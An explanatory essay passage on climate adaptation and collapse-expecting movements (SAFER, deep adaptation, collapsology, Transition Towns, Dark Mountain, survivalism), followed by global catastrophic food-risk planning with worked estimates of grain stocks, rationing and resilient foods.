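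In Britain, the Climate Majority Project is trying to become that agent. Its co-director is the philosopher Rupert Read, who also took part in the deep adaptation debate. According to Prospect, he helped launch the protest movement Extinction Rebellion in 2018 but had concluded by 2020 that it was not working. He now wants a "moderate flank" for people who do not think of themselves as activists, and is working on it with Caroline Lucas, a former Green MP.

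The Climate Majority Project's SAFER campaign (Strategic Adaptation for Emergency Resilience), which began in July 2025, asks the government for a national adaptation strategy, with money for local authorities to carry it out. It prefers "upstream" measures, such as restoring peat bogs to hold back rainwater, to "downstream" ones like flood walls. It wants communities to prepare for the threats particular to their area, adapt homes, train people in practical skills and build the trust that neighbours will need in an emergency. It also counts grief and anxiety as climate impacts and wants adaptation plans to fund help with them. *Adaptation* (Climate Majority Project and Read, 2026) rejects the government's household preparedness advice as "hunkering down with a stockpile of beans".

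Bright Green's *Burning planet* (2025) sets out the political stages that Read expects. As damage grows, voters demand protection and governments respond with quick fixes. When these disappoint, strategic adaptation gains support, and people who have seen its limits then back deeper emissions cuts.

The People's Emergency Briefing is a 50-minute film from a separate but allied campaign, the National Emergency Briefing. The campaign made it from a November 2025 event in Westminster, where ten experts addressed more than 1,200 politicians and other leaders, and added commentary by the broadcaster Chris Packham. Volunteers have shown the film in village halls, churches and workplaces since spring 2026. In *Host a screening of the People's Emergency Briefing*, the campaign asks hosts to invite their MP and hold a discussion afterwards. The campaign wants the government to broadcast a live briefing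 by independent experts, introduced by the prime minister, to open the way for a "wartime-scale response". By mid-October 2026, 164 of the 650 MPs supported the call, according to one of them, Arthur (2026), in *From Screening to Action*.

The Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations (CAST), a British research centre, worked with the campaign to survey audiences. In CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), 87 per cent of respondents felt more motivated to act after the film, and the share who were extremely worried about climate change rose from 68 to 83 per cent. The audience was therefore already very worried before the film. Only about half as many people completed the second survey as the first, and the most enthusiastic may have been more likely to complete both. CAST also found that each extra screening in a constituency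 was associated with a 17 per cent rise in the weekly odds of its MP signing. The film may explain part of that rise, but constituencies with many committed campaigners would produce both more screenings and more letters to the MP.

In *After record-breaking heatwaves, can Britain's new Prime Minister deliver on climate adaptation?* (Resilience, 2026), Read and Lucas say they think the official advisers have given the public an incomplete account. They complain that the Climate Change Committee's long report has one short paragraph on a shutdown of the AMOC, the Atlantic current system that keeps Britain mild, and ignores the concerns in two government reports that ministers have largely withheld. They welcome shutters and heat pumps but say the committee missed the chance to recommend one strategy across all sectors. They add that the committee's own citizens' panel wanted durable measures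 even at a higher initial cost.

Read and Lucas have a point about catastrophic risks, which the committee left out of its costing. But SAFER does not adequately address those risks either. Read and Lucas themselves say that an AMOC shutdown could make it impossible to grow crops across most of the UK, and peat bogs and help from neighbours would not replace the lost food.

Other critics find the campaign too mild. Adam Aron, a psychology professor and climate organiser in California, attended the launch and wrote *Is it strategic to refocus towards climate adaptation?* (2025). He agrees with starting from people's material interests, but notes that the SAFER report does not contain the words "capitalism" or "ownership", although private companies run much of Britain's water, power and rail. By Pelling's standard, Aron is right that this is a modest kind of transformation. Read and Lucas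 accept that because they hope to attract people who would be put off by talk of capitalism.

### Vagueness, cost, consent and attachment to place

Aron and Read can disagree about what counts as transformation partly because the word is loosely defined. Rachel Godfrey-Wood and Lars Otto Naess, in *Adapting to Climate Change*, found that its meaning varies so much among researchers that it is unclear how to put it into practice. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide for coastal planners, lists the Thames Barrier as an example of transformation, and Kates and colleagues cite the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. Pelling would be unlikely to see a change in the distribution of power in a barrier that protects existing property. Supporters of transformation can respond by naming the change they want in each case, such as a building ban, a new tenancy law or a transfer of land. If a minister announces a "transformative"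 plan but cannot name such a change, the plan is probably just to build larger defences.

Cost is a harder problem. Kates and colleagues report early estimates of $20 million to $200 million for moving each Alaskan coastal village of 250 to 600 people. Federal research suggests that more than 13 million Americans may have to leave the coasts this century. At 2.5 people per household and Louisiana's $1.3 million per household, moving them would cost nearly $7 trillion. A large programme should cost much less per home than a pilot that builds its own subdivision, but no government has shown how much less. Moving people also does not guarantee less exposure overall. Communities relocated after the 1993 Mississippi flood, but new building elsewhere on the floodplain put more property at risk.

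Supporters reply that staying is expensive too. IIED (2025), a development research institute, warns that relying only on incremental change may raise costs and losses. Governments can also spread the expense by acting early. Under a "rolling easement", for instance, owners may build near the shore if they agree to give up the land when the sea reaches it, so nobody has to buy them out later.

Consent is difficult even when nobody is forced to leave. A family that can accept a new house or stay outside the levee has a choice, but the government has made staying much worse. Cost-benefit analysis adds to the unfairness because protecting cheap homes saves less money, so poorer places are less likely to qualify for a wall. The San Juan Daily Star reports that some islanders balked at the state's early demand that they demolish their old homes, and that others struggled with the legal documents.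 Fiji's rule of consent at every stage is good in principle, but it works only if villagers who refuse still get some protection where they are.

Money cannot fully make up for the loss of a place. Planners can reduce the loss by moving neighbours together, choosing a site nearby and keeping the old land open for fishing and visits to graves. Chris Brunet, who moved from Isle de Jean Charles, had never expected to see the relocation happen. He told reporters that "it's not a celebration", according to an article carried by KRDO.

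## Deep adaptation and other movements that expect collapse

Jem Bendell expects most countries to lose their normal way of life within the lifetimes of people now alive. He wrote *Deep Adaptation* (Bendell, 2018) to tell colleagues in corporate sustainability that their work could no longer achieve its purpose. Far more people read it than he had expected, and some of them formed a movement. Older groups that expect collapse range from French writers on the subject to Americans who keep a year's food in the basement. These groups and Bendell's followers disagree about whom preparation is for and whether the state should have any part in it.

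### The argument of the 2018 paper

Bendell begins by claiming that climate change has become non-linear, meaning that its effects grow out of proportion to the emissions that cause them. Arctic sea ice is a leading example, because melting ice exposes darker water, which warms up and helps to melt more ice. He cites a 2014 estimate that the lost reflectivity was already adding a quarter as much heating as thirty years of carbon dioxide emissions. He points to accelerating sea-level rise and rising methane as well. He grants that non-linear change can pause, but thinks it reasonable to regard processes this large as unstoppable.

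That is a big step, because a feedback can amplify warming without making it run away. If each degree of warming melts enough ice to cause another quarter of a degree, an initial degree leads to a further quarter, then a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of about 1.33 degrees. The total grows without limit only if each degree causes at least one more.

Bendell next claims that emission cuts will come too late. In 2013 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit about 270 billion more tonnes of carbon and stay below 2°C. At the rate of about 11 billion tonnes a year, that left some 25 years. Bendell thought this too optimistic because economies change slowly and emissions were still rising. One scientist calculated that machines for removing carbon dioxide would have to be scaled up two-million-fold within two years. Bendell had more hope for soils, seagrass and kelp, and calculated that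 better grazing on a tenth of the world's pasture and fodder land could absorb a quarter of emissions. Even so, he expected serious disruption. He still calls cutting emissions "more critical than ever", though readers sometimes think he considers it pointless.

He expected disruption to the "basic functioning" of societies, including rich ones, within ten years, and massive damage to farming within twenty. He told readers to imagine their own lives without power or tap water, and with the fear of "being violently killed before starving to death".

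The crop studies he cites project alarming but slower losses. One projects that Chinese yields will fall by 36 per cent for rice, 18 per cent for wheat and 45 per cent for maize by the end of the century. Another projects that Indian wheat yields will fall by 6 to 23 per cent in the 2050s. Losses on that scale would make food expensive and could start riots. Whether they would bring down a state depends on imports, reserves, rationing and policing, which the paper does not examine. The step from crop losses to collapse is the weakest in the argument, and climate scientists have also disputed earlier steps, especially his treatment of ice and methane.

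Bendell concluded that people should rethink their work and lives. He warned academics that they might have to quit a job or even a career, and he himself stopped researching corporate sustainability. He wanted people to study how a small community could make aspirin, how councils could help neighbours trade through a local currency, and who would secure nuclear sites while a state was failing.

This advice can still make sense if the forecast is somewhat uncertain. Rupert Read, the philosopher behind the SAFER campaign, edited a 2021 book on deep adaptation with Bendell and argues on precautionary grounds that a serious chance of collapse is reason enough to prepare. But what people should do depends on how likely collapse is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten can keep paying into a pension and also store some food, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Abandoning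 the pension makes sense only if collapse is inevitable or close to it.

### What Bendell revised, and what he argues now

In July 2020 Bendell issued a second edition that qualified his central claim, though he called the changes a light edit. The original asked readers to reassess their lives in the face of "an inevitable near-term social collapse". The revision adds "what I believe to be" before "inevitable", and its abstract states that the paper "does not prove the inevitability of such collapse". Bendell explains that proof would require analysing social, economic, political and cultural factors. His own conviction came from an unpublished overview of those factors.

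He also loosened the premise of the whole agenda, which is now that collapse is "likely, inevitable or already unfolding". The edit is not quite consistent, because another passage still assumes that collapse is inevitable. One of his smaller corrections reduced an estimate of the extra warming from an ice-free Arctic, changing "double" to 50 per cent.

Bendell observed that people choose a scenario partly for the story they are willing to live with, and to his credit he included himself. He chose "inevitable collapse, probable catastrophe and possible extinction". Because he partly chose this forecast, others can't check it, which makes it less useful to them.

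He then spent two years on further research with a team. In *Breaking Together* (2023), he argued that collapse was already well under way. According to a 2026 profile in Grist, an American environmental magazine, the book dates the start to before 2016, when measures of quality of life around the world began to level off or decline. The title of his article *I was wrong to conclude collapse is inevitable* (Resilience, 2023) is ironic, as he meant that collapse had already begun. But he also accepted in the article that he had not properly defined collapse or said what would be collapsing.

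Bendell now argues, in *What do we value most?* (Resilience, 2026), that a society has collapsed if it cannot recover what it has lost, however slowly the loss happens. He expects most people to experience collapse as a rising cost of living. This is far milder than the scene with the dry taps, and easier to believe. It is also harder to test, because ten years of decline cannot show that the decline is permanent. Americans in 1938, for example, could have mistaken the Depression for a permanent decline.

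The evidence has not consistently supported Bendell either. The UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, fell worldwide in 2020 and 2021 but then rose past its earlier peak. Bendell acknowledges a slight recent improvement in much of Africa and Latin America, but expects fuel and fertiliser shortages and record heat to reverse it. He has at least partly withdrawn his prediction in *Breaking Together* that industrial consumer lifestyles would probably vanish from most countries by the end of this decade, telling Grist that he regretted being so specific about the date.

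### The four questions in a coastal town

Bendell framed deep adaptation as a set of questions because he thought a detailed programme would assume more control than anyone has. The first version had three questions, and he added a fourth, about reconciliation, in 2019. The questions are easier to judge when applied to a particular place, such as an invented town of 6,000 people behind an ageing sea wall. The town has a fuel depot beside the harbour, 200 houses on the seafront, a small clinic, and fields that farmers drained from a salt marsh a century ago.

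| Question | Bendell's examples | What the town might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience: what do we most want to keep, and how? | Valued norms and behaviours | Keep the clinic and the volunteer lifeboat crew, and give both their own power supply |
| Relinquishment: what must we let go of so as not to make matters worse? | Withdrawing from coastlines; shutting vulnerable industrial sites; expecting to consume less | Empty and close the depot before a flood reaches it; move the seafront households inland |
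| Restoration: what could we bring back to help us? | Rewilding; seasonal diets; play without electronics; more local production | Let the fields return to marsh, which weakens storm waves; reopen the allotments |
| Reconciliation: with what and whom can we make peace? | Facing "our mutual mortality" | Agree what the seafront families are owed, and what to do about the graves near the shore |

A competent council might do most of this even if it did not expect collapse. Closing the depot and restoring the marsh would reduce harm either way, and both are familiar planning measures. Expecting collapse matters more where the town depends on outsiders. A conventional planner would give the clinic a generator and assume that diesel deliveries resume within the week. A resident who expected collapse would ask how the clinic could manage for three months without deliveries, and might spend the money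 for a new scanner on solar panels, stored medicines and first-aid training. If deliveries continued, patients would have gone without the scanner for little benefit.

The questions also leave open who decides. Seafront owners would want to keep a sea wall that taxpayers on the hill would give up. Planned adaptation has budgets, public inquiries and elections to settle such disputes, whereas Bendell offers "community dialogue", which may favour people who have time to attend meetings.

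Even so, the questions could improve how planners set their objectives. Cost-benefit analysis captures little of a burial ground's value, and Fiji's prime minister cited burial grounds as one reason villagers refuse to leave. In 2017 a charity in the English city of Peterborough used part of the framework for a festival, with a whole day on relinquishment. Bendell reports that this allowed a more open conversation than a focus on resilience alone would have.

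He has since added two questions and says the set is now complete. The "reclamation" question is what people can take back from dominant systems and beliefs, and the "regeneration" question is what they can nurture out of love of life. Reclamation makes the framework more political. In our town, residents might ask who owns the harbour. In *Approaching the 5th Anniversary of the Deep Adaptation Forum*, Bendell (2023) quotes his book's case for building networks and policy ideas so that people are ready to oversee state institutions when systems fail. He rejects the revolutionary strategy of Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, as unlikely to help in most countries.

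### From a rejected paper to a movement

Bendell first sent the paper to the *Sustainability Accounting, Management and Policy Journal*, where he had been a guest editor. By his account, the reviewers asked for major changes that he thought either impossible or inappropriate. They wanted him to build on existing scholarship, and one asked him not to dishearten readers with talk of inevitable collapse. In *The study on collapse they thought you should not*, Bendell (2018) complained that a reviewer also found no "new or significant information" in the paper, which he took to mean that the reviewer had mistaken it for one more warning about climate change.

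The request to build on earlier work was more reasonable than Bendell allowed. He replied that management scholars had written nothing that started from global collapse. That may be true, but Tainter's book was thirty years old and the French collapse literature had been growing since 2015. In the second edition, Bendell admits that he had not known about the research on collapse and catastrophic risk. The complaint about disheartening readers is harder to defend, because a reviewer should first ask whether a conclusion is correct. Bendell saw that complaint as evidence of denial within his profession.

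His university institute published the paper on 27 July 2018. Within a month, without any publicity, he had received 300 emails from strangers. He reports more than half a million downloads in the first year, and told Grist that the total passed a million within about eighteen months. Volunteers translated it into many languages.

Some British readers of Bendell's paper quit their jobs to join Extinction Rebellion, whose members blocked roads to demand faster emission cuts. Its organisers had begun planning before the paper appeared, but Bendell supplied the movement with recruits and some of its vocabulary. He wrote a chapter for its handbook, and in *Women's Leadership and Ecofeminism in the Metacrisis* (Bendell, 2026) he recalls giving the opening speech at its Oxford Circus protest in April 2019. The link surprised him because he had told people that cuts would come too late to save their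 way of life, yet they were getting arrested to demand cuts.

Bendell created the Deep Adaptation Forum in March 2019 to connect the people who were writing to him. Some potential funders wanted a think tank or a lobby group, but he refused. Almost a year after the launch, the forum reported as many as 15,000 participants across its social networks, supported by six paid freelancers and more than fifty volunteers. Bendell left the organising team in October 2020 and the governing body in February 2021, partly because he wanted to express his own views on politics and spirituality without committing the forum to them.

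Members of the Deep Adaptation Forum mostly talk, meditate and look after one another. The forum holds most of its events on Zoom, usually free, for adults who recognise the likelihood of collapse. In "deep relating", participants describe only what they are feeling and noticing at that moment. "Earth listening" was a weekly 90-minute session of guided meditation on the natural world. *Views on Unlearning and Radical Collective Change in the Deep Adaptation Forum* (Cavé, 2022) reports a survey of participants. Several earth listeners said they felt closer to nature and more confident, and some said the sessions had helped them with old traumas. Members of a business and finance group had changed their practice less. When asked what collective change the world needs, respondents mentioned compassion and connection more than new political and economic structures.

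These surveys drew only 17 and 15 replies, many from very active members, so they describe the forum's enthusiasts. Cavé also belonged to the forum's core team. Polls of the much larger Facebook group from about 2022 suggest that others wanted something more practical. The Deep Adaptation Forum found that 30 per cent most hoped for ways to meet members nearby, and 19 per cent for ways to learn about the practical side.

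The Hungarian branch has gone furthest in that direction. Its Facebook group has more than 25,000 members, and people meet in person in 16 places. A moderator told Grist that the group offers self-defence classes and training in permaculture, a way of growing food that imitates natural ecosystems. Outside Hungary, members have been mostly white, well educated and comfortably off.

The Deep Adaptation Forum, the movement's central forum, is still running in 2026 on a modest scale. Volunteers took over its governance in September 2023 and work in six self-organising groups, with some minimally paid technical help, according to its page *The Functional Circles & Connecting Circle of DAF Governance*. That page, updated in December 2025, puts the number of participants in the "thousands". The forum's *Let's get connected* advertises about a dozen types of Zoom group each month, and the forum scheduled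 a facilitators' session on "embodiment" for February 2026. It looks much more like a support network than a political movement. Joining a Facebook group takes one click, so membership figures are a poor measure of how many people have changed how they live.

### Collapsology, Transition Towns, Dark Mountain and survivalism

People often group these movements together as "doomers", but they expect different things and would protect different people.

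| Movement | What its members expect | Whom they would save | What they want from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep adaptation | The end of industrial consumer societies, perhaps already under way | Anyone willing to take part, and their neighbours | Little; the forum does not lobby |
| Collapsology | The collapse of industrial civilisation within a generation or so, from several linked causes | Local communities that cooperate | Some want rationing and local food policy; others have given up on it |
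| Transition Towns | Less oil and a harsher climate, which a town can prepare for | The whole town | A helpful local council |
| Dark Mountain | A long unravelling that nobody can manage | Nobody in particular; its concern is culture and wild nature | Nothing |
| Survivalism | A sudden breakdown, from almost any cause | The household or a small group | Mainly to be left alone |

Pablo Servigne, an agronomist, and Raphaël Stevens, a specialist in resilience, coined the word "collapsology" in *How Everything Can Collapse*, published in French in 2015. They compare industrial civilisation to an accelerating car. Its fuel is running low, because oil companies must spend more and more energy to extract each barrel. It is leaving the road, because it has damaged the climate and the living world beyond safe limits. Its steering has locked, because people have built cities, farms and pensions around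 fossil fuels and growth. It is also fragile, because banks, ports and power grids depend on one another so closely that one failure can spread to the rest. Even if clean energy solved the climate problem, it would not answer the other parts of their argument.

Servigne and Stevens borrow their definition of collapse from Yves Cochet, a former French environment minister. He defines it as a process after which services under legal control can no longer provide most of the population with basic needs, such as water, food, housing and energy, at a reasonable cost. Unlike Bendell's wording, this sets a threshold. In 2017 Cochet wrote that collapse was possible from 2020, probable by 2025 and certain by about 2030. Servigne and Stevens are more careful. They accept that nobody can prove what such a complex system will do, and ask people to use intuition alongside science. Their case for preparing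 therefore rests on prudence, much as Read's does.

Collapsologists put their hopes in mutual aid, which Servigne considers as natural to living things as competition. Some also address public policy. Servigne wrote a 2013 report on resilient food systems for the Green group in the European Parliament, and Cochet has called for rationing. Their ideas reached well beyond the Greens. In a 2019 survey for the Fondation Jean-Jaurès, a French think tank, 65 per cent of French respondents agreed that civilisation as they knew it would collapse in the coming years.

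The Transition movement is older and more cheerful than Deep Adaptation. Rob Hopkins, an English permaculture teacher, drew up an "energy descent" plan with students in Kinsale, Ireland, in 2005 and helped to start the first official Transition Town in Totnes, Devon, the next year. Residents imagine their town prospering on much less oil, then work backwards to plan what they must do each year to get there. Transition groups have set up community gardens, repair workshops, locally owned solar panels and, in Totnes, a local currency that lasted until 2019. Hopkins advised groups to build good relations with their councils but not to wait for permission to act.

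The expected oil shortage did not come when predicted, because American drillers more than doubled their country's output between 2008 and 2019. The gardens and solar panels were still worth having, which is a strength of preparations that do not depend on one forecast. In *Why Deep Adaptation needs re-localisation*, Bendell calls the Transition network Britain's most prominent localisation movement. He likes local production because it avoids single points of failure. But he also cites the philosopher John Foster, who counts dabbling in a Transition group among the ways environmentalists keep busy without facing how bad things are.

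The writers Paul Kingsnorth and Dougald Hine founded the Dark Mountain Project in 2009 with a manifesto called *Uncivilisation*. They thought that environmentalists had begun to deceive themselves about saving industrial society, and that writers should stop telling stories of endless progress in which humans stand apart from nature. The project publishes books of essays, fiction and art. It has never offered a plan, but it influenced people who did. Hine, for example, was among those who encouraged Bendell to write his paper.

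The journalist George Monbiot argued against Kingsnorth in the *Guardian* that year. He said the Earth might support only one or two billion people without industrial civilisation, so accepting the end of that civilisation means accepting billions of deaths. Kingsnorth denied that he longed for apocalypse and thought Monbiot was defending a system that could not last out of fear. The exchange did not settle whether collapse was coming, but Monbiot's objection applies to every movement in the table, because community gardens cannot feed whole cities.

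Survivalists, or preppers, take the narrowest view of whom to save. The movement grew in the United States during the inflation, oil shocks and nuclear fears of the 1970s. Some of its writers advise people to move to thinly populated states and arm themselves against the hungry. Vanessa Machado de Oliveira, a scholar of societal transformation, told Grist that prepping is one of five common reactions to the idea of collapse, along with avoidance, partying, wanting to die and hating humanity.

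Not all preppers are armed loners. The British sociologist Michael Mills spent time with 39 preppers in 18 American states for a 2019 study and found that many were preparing for the kinds of disaster that government and news media had warned them about. They stored supplies similar to those officials recommend, but in larger quantities. More recently, some people have tried to present prepping as a way to help neighbours.

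Preparing with neighbours is more practical than stockpiling alone. A household that shares a year's food with fifty others will run out in about a week, and one that refuses to share must defend its food from all fifty. Both problems can be avoided if many households each store a little, or if a public body stores a lot. After starting an organic farm in Bali, Bendell told Grist that having your own garden was in some ways little better than having your own bunker, because hundreds of people nearby would also need to eat. He offered free farming courses, but local farmers had little time and less interest than he had hoped.

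### People already living through collapse

Bendell's warning that collapse meant hunger and fear "in your own life" assumed that his readers had not yet experienced either, but many people already have. The Conversation's *If the world's systems are already cracking due to climate change*, an essay on Bendell's later book, lists several objections to deep adaptation, including that it runs counter to a politics of climate justice. On this view, comfortable people in rich countries noticed the danger only when it threatened them, and they call it "collapse" as though it were new.

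In 2018, Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, made the point about climate writing in general. Many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia, after losing their land, their animals and often their children to colonial governments. The forebears of the Jean Charles Choctaw, for example, took refuge on the island during the forced removals of the nineteenth century. The important question for such a community is who took what from whom, which is not among the original four questions.

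The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz raised a different objection to collapsology, also in 2018. He argued that fossil-fuelled capitalism was thriving and that this was the tragedy, because rich countries could go on for a long time while poorer people and other species suffered the consequences. If he is right, people who wait for the system to collapse may overlook an injustice that depends on its survival.

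Bendell concedes some of this. In the second edition, he admits that the paper leaves out poverty, racial justice and decolonisation, which he says mattered to him before he wrote it and still do. He draws a lesson in "radical hope" from Native American chiefs who had to imagine a good life on reservations, but adds that Indigenous peoples today deserve support in resisting such oppression. He has also changed his definition of collapse. The version quoted in World Literature Today's *Deep Adaptation, Climate Chaos, and Radical Hope* refers to the end of "industrial consumer" ways of living, where the original had "our normal" ones, so it no longer implies that everyone lives as people in rich countries do.

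The Deep Adaptation Forum has also made changes. Bendell invited experts on decolonisation onto its governing body, and its *DAF Charter* promises material support, "with our money and our bodies", for places where collapse is already unfolding. However, the forum is a volunteer network that relies on donations, so it has little money to send. A circle on diversity and decolonisation met for a time and then dissolved. Its members explain in *DAF Diversity and Decolonising* that they wanted the wider membership to take up the work. This may be sincere, but work left to the whole membership is easy to neglect.

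People who prepare for their own misfortune may be readier to help with someone else's, though the evidence here is a single case described by Bendell, the movement's founder. When India locked down in 2020, migrant construction workers were stranded near Auroville, an experimental town in southern India. Bendell told Grist that the town's deep adaptation group organised help for them quickly because its members had been more or less ready for disaster.

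## Preparing for global catastrophe from any cause

The Auroville group had prepared for ecological breakdown and used those preparations in a pandemic. Researchers of global catastrophic risk want governments to plan for this overlap between catastrophes by preparing for the loss of food, power, trade or working government, whatever the cause.

### Many causes, few kinds of failure

Jehn's *No place to hide* summarises a 2026 review of 152 documents on what makes societies resilient to global catastrophes. The review sorts seven hazards into three types. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and large eruptions can fill the upper atmosphere with soot or dust, which dims the sun and ruins harvests. Cyberattacks, solar storms and electromagnetic pulses can knock out electricity and the industries that need it. Pandemics kill or disable workers. Adapt Research, a New Zealand consultancy, adds that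 international trade collapses in nearly all global catastrophes. A country that can feed people, clean its water and run its hospitals without imports is therefore partly prepared for all three types. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, call this "generalised resilience".

A measure that no single risk justifies can be worth paying for once planners add the risks together. In a hypothetical example, a grain reserve costs $10 billion a year and would prevent $2 trillion of harm in a disaster that wrecked harvests. If such a disaster had only one possible cause, with a 1 in 500 chance each year, the reserve would prevent an average of $4 billion of harm a year, less than it costs. If five independent causes each had that chance, it would prevent about $20 billion a year.

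Planners don't have to agree on how likely each cause is either. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. A planner who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely may still want the reserve because of volcanoes or drought.

Preparing for several catastrophes at once saves effort only if they cause similar failures. Grain in a port silo is useful after a drought, but after a long power cut nobody may be able to mill it or move it. Jehn gives other examples of such trade-offs. An isolated country can keep out a disease more easily, but it is far from help when its grid fails. Small farms that use little fuel or fertiliser keep producing after an industrial breakdown, but they grow less food to begin with. Jehn finds that good government and decentralised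 infrastructure help against all three types with few such trade-offs.

### How large a simultaneous harvest failure could be

Of the sudden shocks that these researchers plan for, the one most closely tied to climate change is the failure in the same year of several breadbaskets, regions that each grow a large share of the world's staple crops. Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua (2026), in *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events*, used climate models to estimate how often drought might hit a record-shattering share of the world's maize land. On an intermediate emissions path, they put the chance of at least one such drought between 2026 and 2099 at 52 per cent (32 to 80 per cent across models), or about 1 per cent a year on average. The main cause is long-term drying in Brazil, Europe and the United States. Fairly bad droughts in several regions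 at once can be enough to break the record by a wide margin, even if none of them is extraordinary for its region.

*Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* cites a similar figure from past data, with the yearly chance of bad weather in every maize breadbasket at once rising from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. These are probabilities of bad weather for one crop, so they are only a rough guide to the chance of a large loss across all cereals.

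The size of the loss can be estimated from past harvests in the world's breadbaskets. According to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*, nine countries and regions grew 56 per cent of the world's wheat, 56 per cent of its maize and 38 per cent of its rice in 2012. *Land–atmosphere feedbacks contribute to crop failure in global rainfed breadbaskets* found that losses averaged about 15 per cent for wheat and 7 per cent for rice in the worst quarter of years between 1983 and 2015. If all nine had such a year together, and other grains did as badly as wheat, the world would lose about 7 per cent of its cereals. If every crop in the nine fell by 25 per cent, the world would lose about 13 per cent. A loss of 10 per cent is a reasonable case to plan for, though it would be far larger than any one-year fall of the past sixty years.

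### What stocks, rationing and animal feed would cover

In December 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecast a world harvest of 3,000 million tonnes and yearly use of 2,974 million. A 10 per cent loss would cut the harvest to 2,700 million tonnes, 274 million short of normal use. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) puts stocks at 32.4 per cent of yearly use, or about 960 million tonnes. In theory, that would last the world about four months with no harvest, or cover the shortfall from a 10 per cent loss every year for three and a half years.

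Much of the grain would not reach the people who needed it. China holds roughly half of the world's stocks, and every country needs to keep some grain moving between farm and bakery. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026), a model of how food shocks spread, assumes that only 20 per cent of stocks can absorb a shock. That would leave about 192 million tonnes, enough to fill the gap for a little over eight months.

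Livestock eat far more coarse grain, such as maize and barley, than people do. FAO forecast that in 2025/26 livestock would eat 927 million tonnes and people 234 million, with another 414 million going to other uses, including ethanol. People eat roughly 1,200 million tonnes of all cereals a year. The table shows, in millions of tonnes, one way to get through two bad harvests in a row.

| | First bad year | Second bad year |
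|---|---|---|
| Gap between the harvest and normal use | 274 | 274 |
| Usable stocks | 192 | 0 |
| Coarse grain diverted from animal feed | 82 (9% of it) | 185 (20%) |
| Rationing of the cereals people eat | 0 | 60 (5%) |
| Coarse grain diverted from fuel and other uses | 0 | 29 (7%) |

So even if a record harvest failure happened twice, the world could still have enough grain, though farmers would slaughter many animals and meat and eggs would become scarce.

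That food might not reach hungry people. The gap is more than half of the 508 million tonnes of cereals that countries trade in a year, and a pig farmer in Iowa will not send maize to Dhaka unless somebody pays for it. Governments that fear shortages also tend to ban exports, which raises prices for importers. *Global food security impacts of extreme weather events*, a study by the food policy research institute IFPRI, models a 25 per cent fall in yields. In its simulations, poverty and hunger rose much more when the fall began in South Asia and in eastern and southern Africa than when it began in Europe and North America. Families in the poorer regions lose their income along with their crop. A plan for simultaneous harvest failures therefore needs money for poor households and agreements to keep trade open, as well as grain silos.

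Some of these arrangements already exist. In 2011 the G20 countries set up the Agricultural Market Information System, through which governments share data on crops and food stocks. They also set up a forum where officials can discuss how to respond to a crisis. Neither can compel a government to keep exporting food. Jehn's review recommends trade agreements in which members settle in advance what they will do after a catastrophe.

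### Food that does not need a normal harvest

A volcanic or nuclear winter could be far worse than a drought. In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that soot from a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would cut world production of food calories by about 90 per cent within a few years. Even if people could reach all the grain now in storage and gave none to animals or distilleries, it would last them less than ten months at the rate they now eat cereals. Storing enough for several years would be extremely expensive.

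The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which the engineer David Denkenberger co-founded in 2017, studies foods that people could produce if ordinary crops failed. Its researchers call these resilient foods. They include seaweed, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. ALLFED's researchers and others use the term "global catastrophic food failure". *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* defines this as a food shortage too large for governments and companies to handle by ordinary means, and lists simultaneous harvest failures from extreme weather among the possible triggers.

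In a 2024 study in *Earth's Future*, Jehn and colleagues simulated seaweed growth in tropical seas after a nuclear war. They found that production could reach the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food demand in 9 to 14 months, with the output divided between food, animal feed and fuel. The main constraint was how fast people could build the farms. There would be little room for delay, because even on the most generous estimate, present food stocks would run out at about the time the seaweed became available. The simulation assumes that shipyards, rope factories and ports keep working after the war. Pilot farms and factories would show how much of this potential is achievable, and they would cost little compared with storing years of grain.

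Resilient foods are less useful in preparing for climate change. In the example above, governments could get through both years by moving existing grain around, which would usually be cheaper than making sugar from trees. Resilient foods would matter more if bad harvests came so often that stocks never recovered.

### Refuges and recovery

If a catastrophe overwhelmed most countries, the survivors would need somewhere to rebuild from. Jehn's review finds that Australia is plausibly the most resilient place, and that only Australia, New Zealand and Japan have evidence of resilience to all three types of hazard. Large islands stay milder when the sun dims because the sea holds heat, and they can close their borders. During the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere.

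But islands depend heavily on ships. According to Adapt Research, a University of Otago study found that New Zealand would struggle to supply most of its commonly prescribed acute-care medicines if world trade fell sharply. Jehn concludes that no place is a complete refuge, and proposes that stable countries such as Australia and New Zealand hold stockpiles and seed banks for others.

Seed banks have already proved useful. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in a mountain in the Norwegian Arctic, stores duplicates of more than a million seed samples from collections around the world. In 2015 it returned seeds to plant scientists who had lost access to their collection near Aleppo during the Syrian war. Protecting knowledge is harder, because a manual for making fertiliser is of little use without trained people, spare parts and natural gas. Some researchers have proposed stocked shelters where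 a few hundred people could survive almost any catastrophe. Nick Beckstead, then at the University of Oxford, reviewed the idea in 2015 and found few disasters in which such a shelter would decide whether humanity recovered, partly because submarines, military bunkers and remote communities already provide some of the same protection.

Shelters make even less sense for climate change. People can wait underground for soot to fall out of the sky, but after five years of warming, the climate would be at least as hot when they came out.

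### Why climate damage fits the model badly

Most of these measures, such as reserves, shelters and emergency powers, suit a shock that ends, after which people restock and rebuild. But much climate damage arrives slowly, returns often and never fully goes away. *Disaster Management Complex*, a law article, notes that sea-level rise and drought run on different timescales from sudden disasters, and that different officials deal with them under different laws. Jehn's review does not include climate change among its seven hazards.

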